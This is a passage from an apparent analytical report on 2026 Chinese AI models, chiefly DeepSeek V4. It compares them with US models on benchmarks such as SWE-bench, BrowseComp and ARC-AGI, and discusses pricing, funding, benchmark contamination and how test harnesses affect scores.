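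V4 came out 15 months after R1, so an anniversary is an unlikely reason for its timing. The Next Web described the gap as about a year and called the timing deliberate for that reason.

### What DeepSeek released in April

DeepSeek (2026) announced two versions, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. According to the model card from DeepSeek (2026), both process only text and have open weights under the MIT license. The table compares them with V3.2. The last two rows are DeepSeek's estimates for a text of one million tokens.

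| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Context window (tokens) | 128,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Computation per new token | 100% | 10% | 27% |
| Memory for earlier tokens | 100% | 7% | 10% |

V4-Pro was larger than any open model that Chinese companies had released before the holiday. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens and then made specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work. It distilled them into a single model, much as Zhipu had used earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers.

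### How V4 handles a million tokens

V3.2 already used the sparse attention that Zhipu adopted for GLM-5, but its indexer becomes expensive in very long texts. V4 reduces that work by first merging neighboring tokens into compressed entries:

compressed entry = Σⱼ wⱼ × entryⱼ

Here entryⱼ is the information stored for token j, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. The model learns how to set the weights, so an important token can count for more than its neighbors. Suppose four tokens hold the values 8, 2, 4 and 6, with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The compressed value is 6.8, close to the first token's value of 8. In the model, each entry is a list of 512 numbers, and each number has its own weights.

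Most of V4-Pro's 61 layers alternate between two kinds of compression:

- **Light compression** produces one entry for every 4 tokens. A million tokens become 250,000 entries, and the indexer selects 1,024 of them for the main attention step. Each entry also draws on the previous four tokens, so neighboring entries overlap.
- **Heavy compression** produces one entry for every 128 tokens, or roughly every 100 English words. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to use all of them without an indexer.

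Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, because the words just before a token usually matter most.

However, merging tokens can blur details. A single digit in a long table might have little effect on an entry that covers 128 tokens. The lightly compressed layers should preserve more of these details, but only if the indexer selects the right entries. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with million-token texts.

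The memory savings matter most to companies that run the model. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* points out that V4 needs about 2 percent as much memory for earlier tokens as a common older attention design. DeepSeek also caches the compressed entries on disk, so the model doesn't reprocess an agent's history with every request.

### Chips and prices

V4 runs on both Chinese and American chips. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported "full support" from Huawei's chips on the day of the release, and Nvidia promoted V4 for its Blackwell chips. DeepSeek had reportedly refused Nvidia and its US rival AMD the early access that chipmakers usually get to tune their hardware for a new model.

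In its technical report, DeepSeek says it tested a routine that lets chips exchange data while they calculate on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The routine made ordinary use of the model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, but the version DeepSeek published is written for Nvidia's CUDA. This doesn't establish which chips DeepSeek used for training, and the model card doesn't mention them.

Gordon called the prices "rock-bottom", which was truer of Flash than of Pro. According to Song's *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system*, Flash cost as little as 0.2 yuan (about $0.03) per million tokens of cached input. The headline of Doolpa's *DeepSeek V4 Preview Released* (2026) gives a price of $1.74 per million tokens for Pro. This is probably the price of uncached input. If so, it was about three times R1's launch price and almost six times the price of MiniMax's faster M2.5.

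### The rumors and the facts

| Claim before the release | What happened |
|---|---|
| V4 would come out in mid-February | DeepSeek released a preview on April 24 |
| It could beat Claude and GPT models at coding | DeepSeek ranked it slightly below the leading closed models in agent tests |
| It could handle extremely long coding prompts | Both versions have a million-token window |
| The chatbot in February was V4 | The window was the same size, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it |
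| DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for part of the training | DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it |

Better US models released during the delay don't fully explain why the coding claim failed. In DeepSeek's internal agent tests, V4-Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only approached Claude Opus 4.5, which was already available when the rumor appeared in January. The employees may have used different tasks in their early tests, or people may have exaggerated the results as they passed them on.

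### Whether V4 repeated the shock of January 2025

V4 doesn't appear to have caused anything like the fall of nearly $600 billion in Nvidia's market value that followed R1. One likely reason is that investors had been reading about V4 for months. Moonshot, Zhipu and others had also released strong open models in the meantime, so another from China was no longer a surprise.

Investors had also had time to see how cheaper AI affected demand for chips. IEEE ComSoc argued in January 2026 that people had used AI much more as it became more efficient, and that this justified the large US investments in data centers. In August, DeepSeek began charging twice as much at busy times as at quiet ones, which suggests that it did not have enough computing power to meet demand.

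Support for Huawei's chips could still hurt Nvidia if it helps Chinese companies do without American hardware. But US export restrictions had already limited Nvidia's sales in China, so investors may have expected part of that loss.

Developers used V4 heavily. Liu Yang (2026) reported in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* that V4-Flash was the second most used model on OpenRouter in July and V4-Pro the fifth. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and its users can easily switch to a cheaper model.

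### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek put the official version of V4-Flash into public testing on July 31. ITHome noted that it has the same design and size as the preview and that only the later stages of its training were new. Even so, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) describes the official version's agent scores as far above those of the V4-Pro preview, which has more than five times as many parameters. DeepSeek used its own harness for the coding tests, and two of the nine tests it listed were in-house. If the gain is real, further training could have improved the April models a lot.

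The official V4-Pro followed on August 13, as DeepSeek tried to regain ground against its Chinese rivals, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). DeepSeek introduced the new peak prices at the same time (DeepSeek, 2026). At first the model was available only through the API, but DeepSeek soon published the weights, an 893-gigabyte download (Willison, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, 2026).

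On September 10, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with 552 billion parameters that can read images. The company said the new model was better, faster and cheaper than V4-Pro. It also said that from September 14 its own service would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready.

V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, which suits agents because they read far more than they write. It needs a quarter of the fast chip memory that the previous generation used for earlier tokens. Off-peak prices per million tokens are $0.15 for new input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported that an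 update on October 17 made the model faster and its answers shorter.

In early November, users thought DeepSeek had begun testing V4.1-Pro. According to 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) ("The long-awaited big one has finally appeared"), the model then offered as V4-Pro passed 32 of 50 tasks run by a developer of agent software, compared with 24 for the August version. But DeepSeek had said it would send V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, so the developer may have been testing that model instead. V4.1-Pro was still missing from DeepSeek's release list in late November.

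### Outside investors

DeepSeek had relied on its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, for funding until 2026. On April 17, a week before V4's release, The Information reported that DeepSeek was seeking outside money for the first time, at a valuation of more than $10 billion. Five days later the valuation had risen to more than $20 billion, and Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest.

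DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June, and Tencent contributed about 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion), according to Liu Xiaojie (2026) in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* ("DeepSeek V4.1 Flash officially released as the model price war continues"). By September there were reports of a second round valuing the company at about 500 billion yuan ($70 billion), and of a possible stock market listing in Shanghai. DeepSeek hadn't commented on either. In October, Peng (2026) summarized reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, again with Tencent's backing.

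## Coding and agent tests against US models

The best Chinese models came within a few points of the best US models on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test for which most developers reported scores in February 2026. US models had a clearer lead on newer problems and longer programming tasks, but Chinese models scored higher on some web search tests.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a model

Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code.

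Two sets of tests then check the change, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model sees neither set and gets credit for a task only if every test passes, so a fix that breaks an unrelated feature scores nothing. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, and each task is worth 0.2 points.

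"Verified" means that software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers checking each one, and removed those that seemed unclear or unfair. The remaining 500 are not very varied. Willison (2026) counted 231 from one project, the web framework Django.

### The February run with one harness

Developers usually run SWE-bench themselves, each with its own harness. In February, the SWE-bench team ran the current models in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model a command line and no other tools. The team says on its website that it doesn't tune this setup to raise scores. The table compares the team's results with the developers' own figures, in percent.

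| Model | Developer's own figure | Benchmark team's run |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 75.8 |
| GLM-5 | 77.8 | 72.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 71.4 (or 70.8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 75.6 |

The February run's results come from Willison's chart, and Anthropic's own figures come from There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. Willison's description of the chart lists eleven values for ten named models, so some of the lower scores may be next to the wrong names. Kimi K2.5 probably scored 70.8 in the run, the figure given in both gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*.

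The Chinese models' scores fell by about 4 to 6 points and the US models' by 4 to 7, with GPT-5.2 losing the most. The scores probably fell because developers in both countries choose a setup that suits their own model. Since the drops were similar in size, they are no evidence that Chinese companies exaggerated more than American ones.

M2.5 finished one point behind Opus 4.5, a difference of five tasks. With 500 tasks, a score near 75 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, so this gap could easily be due to chance, as could Opus 4.5's lead over the newer Opus 4.6. OpenAI's best coding model at the time, GPT-5.3-Codex, wasn't in the run. Willison suggested this was because OpenAI didn't yet offer it through its API.

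### How much the harness matters

MiniMax's published details show how the test setup affects the result. For its main figure, it replaced Claude Code's standard instructions with its own and averaged four runs. It also tested M2.5 and Opus 4.6 in Droid and OpenCode, using each harness's standard instructions.

| Harness | M2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own main test | 80.2 | 80.8 |
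| Droid | 79.7 | 78.9 |
| OpenCode | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| mini-SWE-agent (benchmark team) | 75.8 | 75.6 |

MiniMax presented the Droid and OpenCode results as wins for M2.5, but it led by four tasks on Droid and one on OpenCode. In the table, changing the harness moves either model's score by up to 4 or 5 points, while the two models are never more than 0.8 points apart in the same row. The fairest reading is that they were equally good at this test.

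Zhipu ran GLM-5 in a harness called OpenHands with instructions tailored to the model, according to the paper *GLM-5*. Moonshot AI turned off Kimi K2.5's reasoning mode because the model scored best on this test without it. The benchmark team ran Kimi K2.5 with high reasoning effort, which may partly explain why the team measured a lower score.

A common harness doesn't suit every model equally well, either. In Wizwand's table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 76.0 percent in the SWE-agent harness and 68.4 percent in mini-SWE-agent, while Opus 4.5 drops only 0.4 points. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that on this harder test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3 percent in a simple command-line harness and 50.7 percent in OpenAI's Codex. But Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 percent in the simple harness, more than the 53.4 percent Anthropic had reported.

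### Time limits, repeated runs and the choice of rival

The companies also made reasonable but different choices about how to run Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, so their models didn't take quite the same test. MiniMax gave its model two hours per task on a machine with 8 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. It corrected the setup files of some tasks and repeated a task if the final reply was empty. Zhipu allowed 16 cores and 32 gigabytes in one set of runs and removed the time limit in another. ByteDance Seed left out three tasks because of network restrictions and security concerns.

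Zhipu also ran GLM-5 on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench with clearer instructions, which raised its score from 56.2 to 60.7. In *GLM-5*, Zhipu says this beats Opus 4.5, but the 59.3 it lists for Opus comes from the original version, so the comparison isn't fair.

Averaging several runs makes a score less dependent on luck. Pass@5 instead counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, which gives much higher scores. On one set of fresh problems collected by the SWE-rebench project, Opus 4.6 solved 52.9 percent on an average attempt but 70.8 percent by pass@5. Reasoning effort can matter even more. SWE-rebench reported that high effort nearly doubled the share of problems solved by OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

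Outsiders cannot check some of the results. MiniMax's appendix describes five in-house benchmarks, three of which cover office work. In one, a language model compared M2.5's work with that of other models and picked M2.5's 59 percent of the time. MiniMax also trained M2.5 on office tasks it created, so its tests may resemble the training tasks.

Like Zhipu, ByteDance compared its model mainly with Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.6 was already out. This choice makes almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic reports 80.9 for Opus 4.5 and 80.8 for Opus 4.6. But on new problems from January, Opus 4.6 scored 9 points higher than Opus 4.5.

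In its agent tests, ByteDance listed either a rival's official score or the score from ByteDance's own test, whichever was higher.

### Web search and discarded history

Scores on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts online, depend heavily on what happens when an agent's context fills up. The table compares scores with a full or lightly trimmed history to scores with a harness that deletes the history and lets the agent continue. The figures come from *GLM-5* and Moonshot AI.

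| Model | Without deleting the history | With deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 62.0 | 75.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8 | 59.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0 | 57.8 |

Deleting the history adds 14 to 21 points, so comparing one model's score in the right-hand column with another's in the left would be misleading. Even within the same column, both Chinese models are at least 15 points ahead. MiniMax reported 76.3 percent for M2.5 with deletion, and ByteDance reported 77.3 percent for Doubao 2.0 Pro.

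GPT-5.2's ranking is less clear. Moonshot and Zhipu both list it at 65.8 percent, behind the Chinese models, while ByteDance Seed lists it at 77.9, slightly ahead of Doubao. Moonshot lists 77.9 as GPT-5.2 Pro's score, so ByteDance may have listed the Pro's result for the standard model. ByteDance measured GPT-5.2 at 65.3 under settings matched to Doubao's.

A language model judges whether each answer is correct. Zhipu found that scores changed with the choice of judge and its instructions, and that open models could be biased judges. It therefore used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, with OpenAI's official instructions.

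Chinese models' lead in search didn't extend to every test. On WideSearch, where an agent fills in a large table from the web, ByteDance reports scores of 76.8 percent for GPT-5.2, 76.2 for Opus 4.5 and 74.7 for Doubao. Kimi K2.5 beat all three only when it used its swarm of sub-agents.

### Longer programming tasks

Tests that require more than a single fix separated the models much more. The table gives ByteDance Seed's figures, in percent.

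| Test | Doubao 2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.5 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55.8 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 45.2 | 56.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 46.9 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 | 49.7 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 27.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 39.9 | 34.2 |
| SWE-Evo | 8.5 | 12.5 | 27.1 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

Doubao is within 5 points of every rival on SWE-bench Verified, but GPT-5.2 scores almost twice as high as Doubao on NL2Repo-Bench. In that test, a model builds an entire software project from a written description, so it has to keep many files consistent. Doubao's last place is more convincing because ByteDance designed the test. Every model did poorly on a stricter measure of completion, with GPT-5.2 scoring 8, Gemini 4, and Doubao and both Claude models 3.

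SWE-Evo tests how well a model can develop an existing program further. Opus 4.5 scored more than three times as high as Doubao. In its model card, ByteDance cites the test as an example of the gap between Doubao and Claude, but also praises Doubao's "distinctive gains on SWE-Evo". Doubao came last of the five models compared, and its smaller Lite version scored higher, at 10.6.

The SWE-Evo scores suggest a test of about 48 tasks, of which Claude Opus would have solved 13 and Doubao 4. That gap is probably real, but Doubao, Gemini and GPT-5.2 are only a task or two apart. The test mostly separates Claude from the other models, including the other American ones.

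Results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are less consistent. *GLM-5* lists GLM-5 at 56.2 percent, ahead of GPT-5.2 (54.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (54.2) but behind Opus 4.5 (59.3). Kimi K2.5 scored 50.8. However, ByteDance reports 62.4 for GPT-5.2, which would put GLM-5 behind that model too.

Zhipu's in-house tests help explain why long tasks are harder. In one, models built web apps from lists of requirements, and an AI agent clicked through each app to check whether it met them. On apps made with the Vue toolkit, GLM-5 met 77.1 percent of the requirements and Opus 4.5 met 74.3 percent. But Opus met every requirement in 46.9 percent of the apps, compared with 32.7 percent for GLM-5.

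Each app had about 4.3 requirements on average. If a model's mistakes fell at random, meeting 77.1 percent of the requirements would produce about 0.771^4.3 = 33 percent perfect apps, which is what GLM-5 achieved. The same calculation gives only 28 percent for Opus. Opus did better than that, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer apps, which is more useful to someone who needs a working product.

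Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged this test and might have favored Opus, another Claude model. Zhipu had human experts check 130 of its verdicts, and they agreed with 94 percent.

Zhipu also tested models on a chain of changes to the same program, where an early mistake can spoil later steps. Opus 4.5 completed 61.6 percent of the steps and GLM-5 completed 52.3 percent. GLM-5 was slightly better at finding the right file in a large project, scoring 65.6 percent to Opus 4.5's 64.5 percent, so its weakness seems to be keeping a long series of changes correct.

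### Running a simulated business

In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. Andon Labs, which is independent of the Chinese developers, ran the tests that Zhipu reported.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $4,967 |
| GLM-5 | $4,432 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
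| GLM-4.7 | $2,377 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $1,198 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $1,034 |

GLM-5 earned more than GPT-5.2 and ended with almost four times as much money as Kimi K2.5, although the two Chinese models' developers reported SWE-bench Verified scores only a point apart. Skill at fixing bugs is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model manages a long task outside programming.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

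On February 23, a few days after the benchmark team's run, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. At least six engineers reviewed each task. Some tests require details or extra features that aren't in the issue. For example, one task's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Another task's tests cover three bugs, but the model gets a description of only one.

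About 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84 percent. The best models already scored 81 percent, so they had little room left to show real improvement.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the problems or answers during training. The 12 projects and their fixes are public, and AI developers train models on public code. OpenAI first noticed the problem in GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes.

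OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini gave details of one fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

OpenAI didn't test any Chinese models this way. Those models were probably trained on the same code, since it comes from some of the best-known Python projects, but it is unclear whether this helped them more or less than it helped US models. The examples also don't show how much contamination raised any model's overall score.

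OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, saying it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. On that test, Kimi K2.5 scored 50.7 percent in Moonshot's own run, about 5 points behind GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. But OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken too.

### Results on fresh problems

SWE-rebench avoids much of the contamination by gathering new problems from GitHub every month, because the fixes didn't exist when the developers collected most of their training data. The table compares its results with the February run of SWE-bench Verified.

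| Model | SWE-bench Verified, common harness | SWE-rebench, January (48 tasks) | SWE-rebench, February (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6 | 52.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8 | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8 | 42.1 | 62.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8 | 39.6 | 54.6 |

The January figures come from *GLM-5* and AI-Radar, and the February ones from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. GPT-5.2 ran at medium reasoning effort on SWE-rebench in both months and at high effort on SWE-bench Verified.

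M2.5 was level with Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, but 13 points behind on SWE-rebench's new problems from January and 11 behind on those from February. M2.5 may have benefited more from familiar problems, or it may be worse at the kinds of projects in SWE-rebench, which come from many more sources. Either way, its SWE-bench Verified score made it look closer to the best US model than it was.

GLM-5 did better. In January it was almost 11 points behind Opus 4.6 but less than 2 behind Opus 4.5, the model Zhipu had chosen as its main rival. By February it was only 2.5 points behind Opus 4.6. According to AI Productivity, GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 each solved 70.2 percent of the February problems at least once in five attempts, so GLM-5 could solve as many problems, but less reliably.

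These sets are small. Zhipu's table gives GLM-5's January score an error of about 1.2 points, but that reflects only the variation between repeated runs. A different choice of 48 tasks could easily move the score by 7 points. The two months also aren't directly comparable, because SWE-rebench replaced its limit of 80 steps with a context limit of 128,000 tokens and removed worked examples from the instructions in between.

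Other Chinese models were close in February, with DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring 60.9 percent and Qwen3.5 scoring 59.9 percent. In January, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score of the new Chinese models, at 37.9 percent.

### How the models compare on coding now

By September 2026, SWE-bench Verified could no longer distinguish between the leading models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives 97.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, 96.4 for the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all run with mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

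Those scores also cast doubt on what the test measures. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so if Vals AI used the original tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered badly flawed. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, but memorization from training more likely explains so many passes.

Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid both problems. In DeepSWE, which Epoch AI tracks, people write the tasks from scratch and never add the solutions to the public projects. Its tests check what the finished program does, so a model doesn't have to guess function names.

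An August comparison by Ruby on Rails (2026), a web framework project, shows the differences between models more clearly. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each succeeded in 57. The success rate was 84 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 79 percent for GLM-5.3 and 65 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The best Chinese model nearly matched the best US one at this kind of web programming and beat OpenAI's, while other Chinese models were well behind. The comparison covers only one framework, so it doesn't show whether Chinese models have caught up on the longer tasks where Claude and GPT-5.2 led in February. It also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max, GLM-5.4 and MiniMax M4.

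## Reasoning, knowledge and overall lag behind US models

On composite scores, which combine many tests into one number, the best Chinese models of February 2026 came within a few points of the best US models. They did much worse on puzzles with unfamiliar rules. ByteDance's own results also show that Doubao 2.0 was weak at factual accuracy and recall from long texts. Estimates of how far China lagged overall range from about one to ten months, depending on the model, the tests and the method.

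### The Artificial Analysis index

The best-known composite score is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, GPT-5.2 51, GLM-5 50 and Kimi K2.5 47, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That made GLM-5 the highest-scoring open-weight model.

The index is a weighted average of ten tests focused on economically useful work, covering agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and general abilities. If those four groups count equally, the 3-point gap between GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 could mean that GLM-5 was slightly worse at everything, or that it was 12 points worse in one group and level in the others.

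An average also hides differences between models when some of its tests are too easy. GLM-5 scored 98 percent on τ²-Bench Telecom, in which an agent helps customers with technical problems, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) argues that the index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. By July, agent tasks and short coding problems, the areas Chinese developers had worked on most, made up 58 percent of its weight.

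### What people prefer

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks language models by blind votes. On its coding leaderboard in February, GLM-5 ranked sixth with a score of 1449, level with Gemini 3 Pro and just ahead of Kimi K2.5 at 1447. Opus 4.6 led with 1567. Its 118-point lead over GLM-5 means people would prefer it about 66 percent of the time, a much clearer gap than the one on the Intelligence Index.

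An advantage of voting is that people bring their own requests, which a developer can't look up in advance. But voters often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and they tend to reward long, confident or nicely laid out answers. A developer can therefore train a model to please voters without making it more capable.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how far user votes and scores on hard math problems can diverge. In July it took first place on Arena's leaderboard for front-end code with 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 solved only about 39 percent, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 percent. Voters can easily tell whether a web page looks good, but very few people could judge the proofs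 and calculations in FrontierMath.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a model can work out a rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, and the model has to produce the missing output for a new input. Models receive the grids as numbers, with one number for each color. The following puzzle is a made-up one, much easier than the real ones:

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
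input     output      input     output      input     output
3 0 0 0   3 0 0 0     4 0 0 0   4 0 0 0     7 0 0 0      ?
0 5 5 0   0 0 0 0     0 0 5 0   0 0 0 0     0 5 0 0
0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0     0 0 5 0   0 0 4 0     0 5 5 0
0 0 0 0   0 3 3 0     0 0 0 0   0 0 4 0     0 0 0 0
```

The shape made of 5s falls to the bottom and takes on the number in the top left corner. So the L-shape in the test grid moves down one row and turns into 7s. Real puzzles have larger grids and often combine several rules.

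People can solve them without any training. Every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of the organization that runs the test. ARC Prize reports top scores only on puzzles it doesn't publish. One set of these puzzles is called "semi-private" because ARC Prize has to send them to AI companies' servers to test their models.

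At the start of March 2026, ARC Prize posted the semi-private results of four Chinese models on X. Blockchain.News' *ARC-AGI-2 Results* (2026) relayed the figures:

| Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | $0.28 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 5% | $0.17 |
| GLM-5 | 5% | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | $0.12 |

ARC Prize noted that all four models scored below the leading US companies' models of July 2025. GLM-5 was therefore at least seven months behind on this test, though it was one point behind GPT-5.2 on the Intelligence Index.

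One possible reason is that the Chinese models generalize less well, so they can do the kinds of task they trained on but struggle with new ones. Training on US models' outputs might produce the same pattern. But ByteDance's figures suggest that not all Chinese models share this weakness. ByteDance Seed reports a score of 37.5 percent for Doubao 2.0 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (31.1) and Claude Opus 4.5 (29.1) but behind GPT-5.2 (57.5).

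Those figures warrant some caution because ByteDance doesn't say which puzzle set it used. It probably ran at least some of the tests on the public set, since ARC Prize keeps the others from developers. The score ByteDance gives for GPT-5.2 is also higher than the 52.9 percent that IntuitionLabs lists as OpenAI's reported result. The public puzzles have been online for anyone to train on, so Doubao might do worse on the semi-private ones.

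Some US models also scored low in ByteDance's table. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini got 3.5 percent, about the same as GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got in ARC Prize's test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 13.6 percent.

Another possibility is that US companies trained their models on more puzzles of this kind, which would explain part of their lead. There is some evidence that developers train on such puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's own analysis, mentions models that matched the numbers in the grids to the right colors without being told which number stood for which color. They had most likely learned this from ARC puzzles in their training data.

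The Chinese models may also have scored badly because so little was spent on each puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that scores usually rise as a model reasons for longer and then level off. But low spending can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5 cost almost as much per puzzle as Kimi K2.5 and scored less than half as well. ARC Prize reported that the winning system in its 2025 competition solved 24 percent of a different hidden set for $0.20 per puzzle. Its makers had built it for these puzzles, which again suggests that practice matters more than money.

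The best evidence came two months later, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran DeepSeek's V4-Pro on the semi-private set. V4-Pro scored 46 percent, compared with 63 for Opus 4.6 and 79 for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 (CAISI, 2026). CAISI averages results differently from ARC Prize and let V4 reason as long as it could, so the score isn't strictly comparable with the 4 percent for V3.2. Even so, a rise that large in under five months makes a lasting inability to generalize very unlikely. The score doesn't show whether DeepSeek taught V4 to reason better about new problems or just trained it on many similar puzzles.

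ARC Prize has since introduced ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must explore an interactive environment and work out the goal. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Because the best US models score so close to zero, the test can't measure how far Chinese models lag behind them.

### Knowledge and long texts

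ByteDance published the widest set of results for any of the February models, including many unfavorable ones. The table gives a selection, in percent.

| Test | Task | Doubao 2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 88.9 | 92.4 | 86.9 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 94.2 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 93.3 |
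| Humanity's Last Exam (text, no tools) | Expert questions in many subjects | 32.4 | 29.9 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 36.0 | 36.8 | 48.6 | 72.1 |
| FActScore | Getting the facts right in a long answer | 71.2 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| MRCR v2 | Finding one of eight similar passages | 54.0 | 89.4 | 56.2 | 79.7 |
| Graphwalks BFS | Tracing connections through a long list | 68.9 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 79.9 |
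| LongBench v2 | Understanding long documents | 63.8 | 63.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |

Doubao kept up with the US models in science and mathematics. On SimpleQA Verified, Google's Gemini answered twice as many questions correctly as Doubao, but GPT-5.2 did no better than Doubao. The result mostly shows that Gemini had unusually broad knowledge. Size probably matters, because a model without a search tool can only use facts stored in its parameters. ByteDance's smaller versions, Lite and Mini, scored 24.0 and 18.9.

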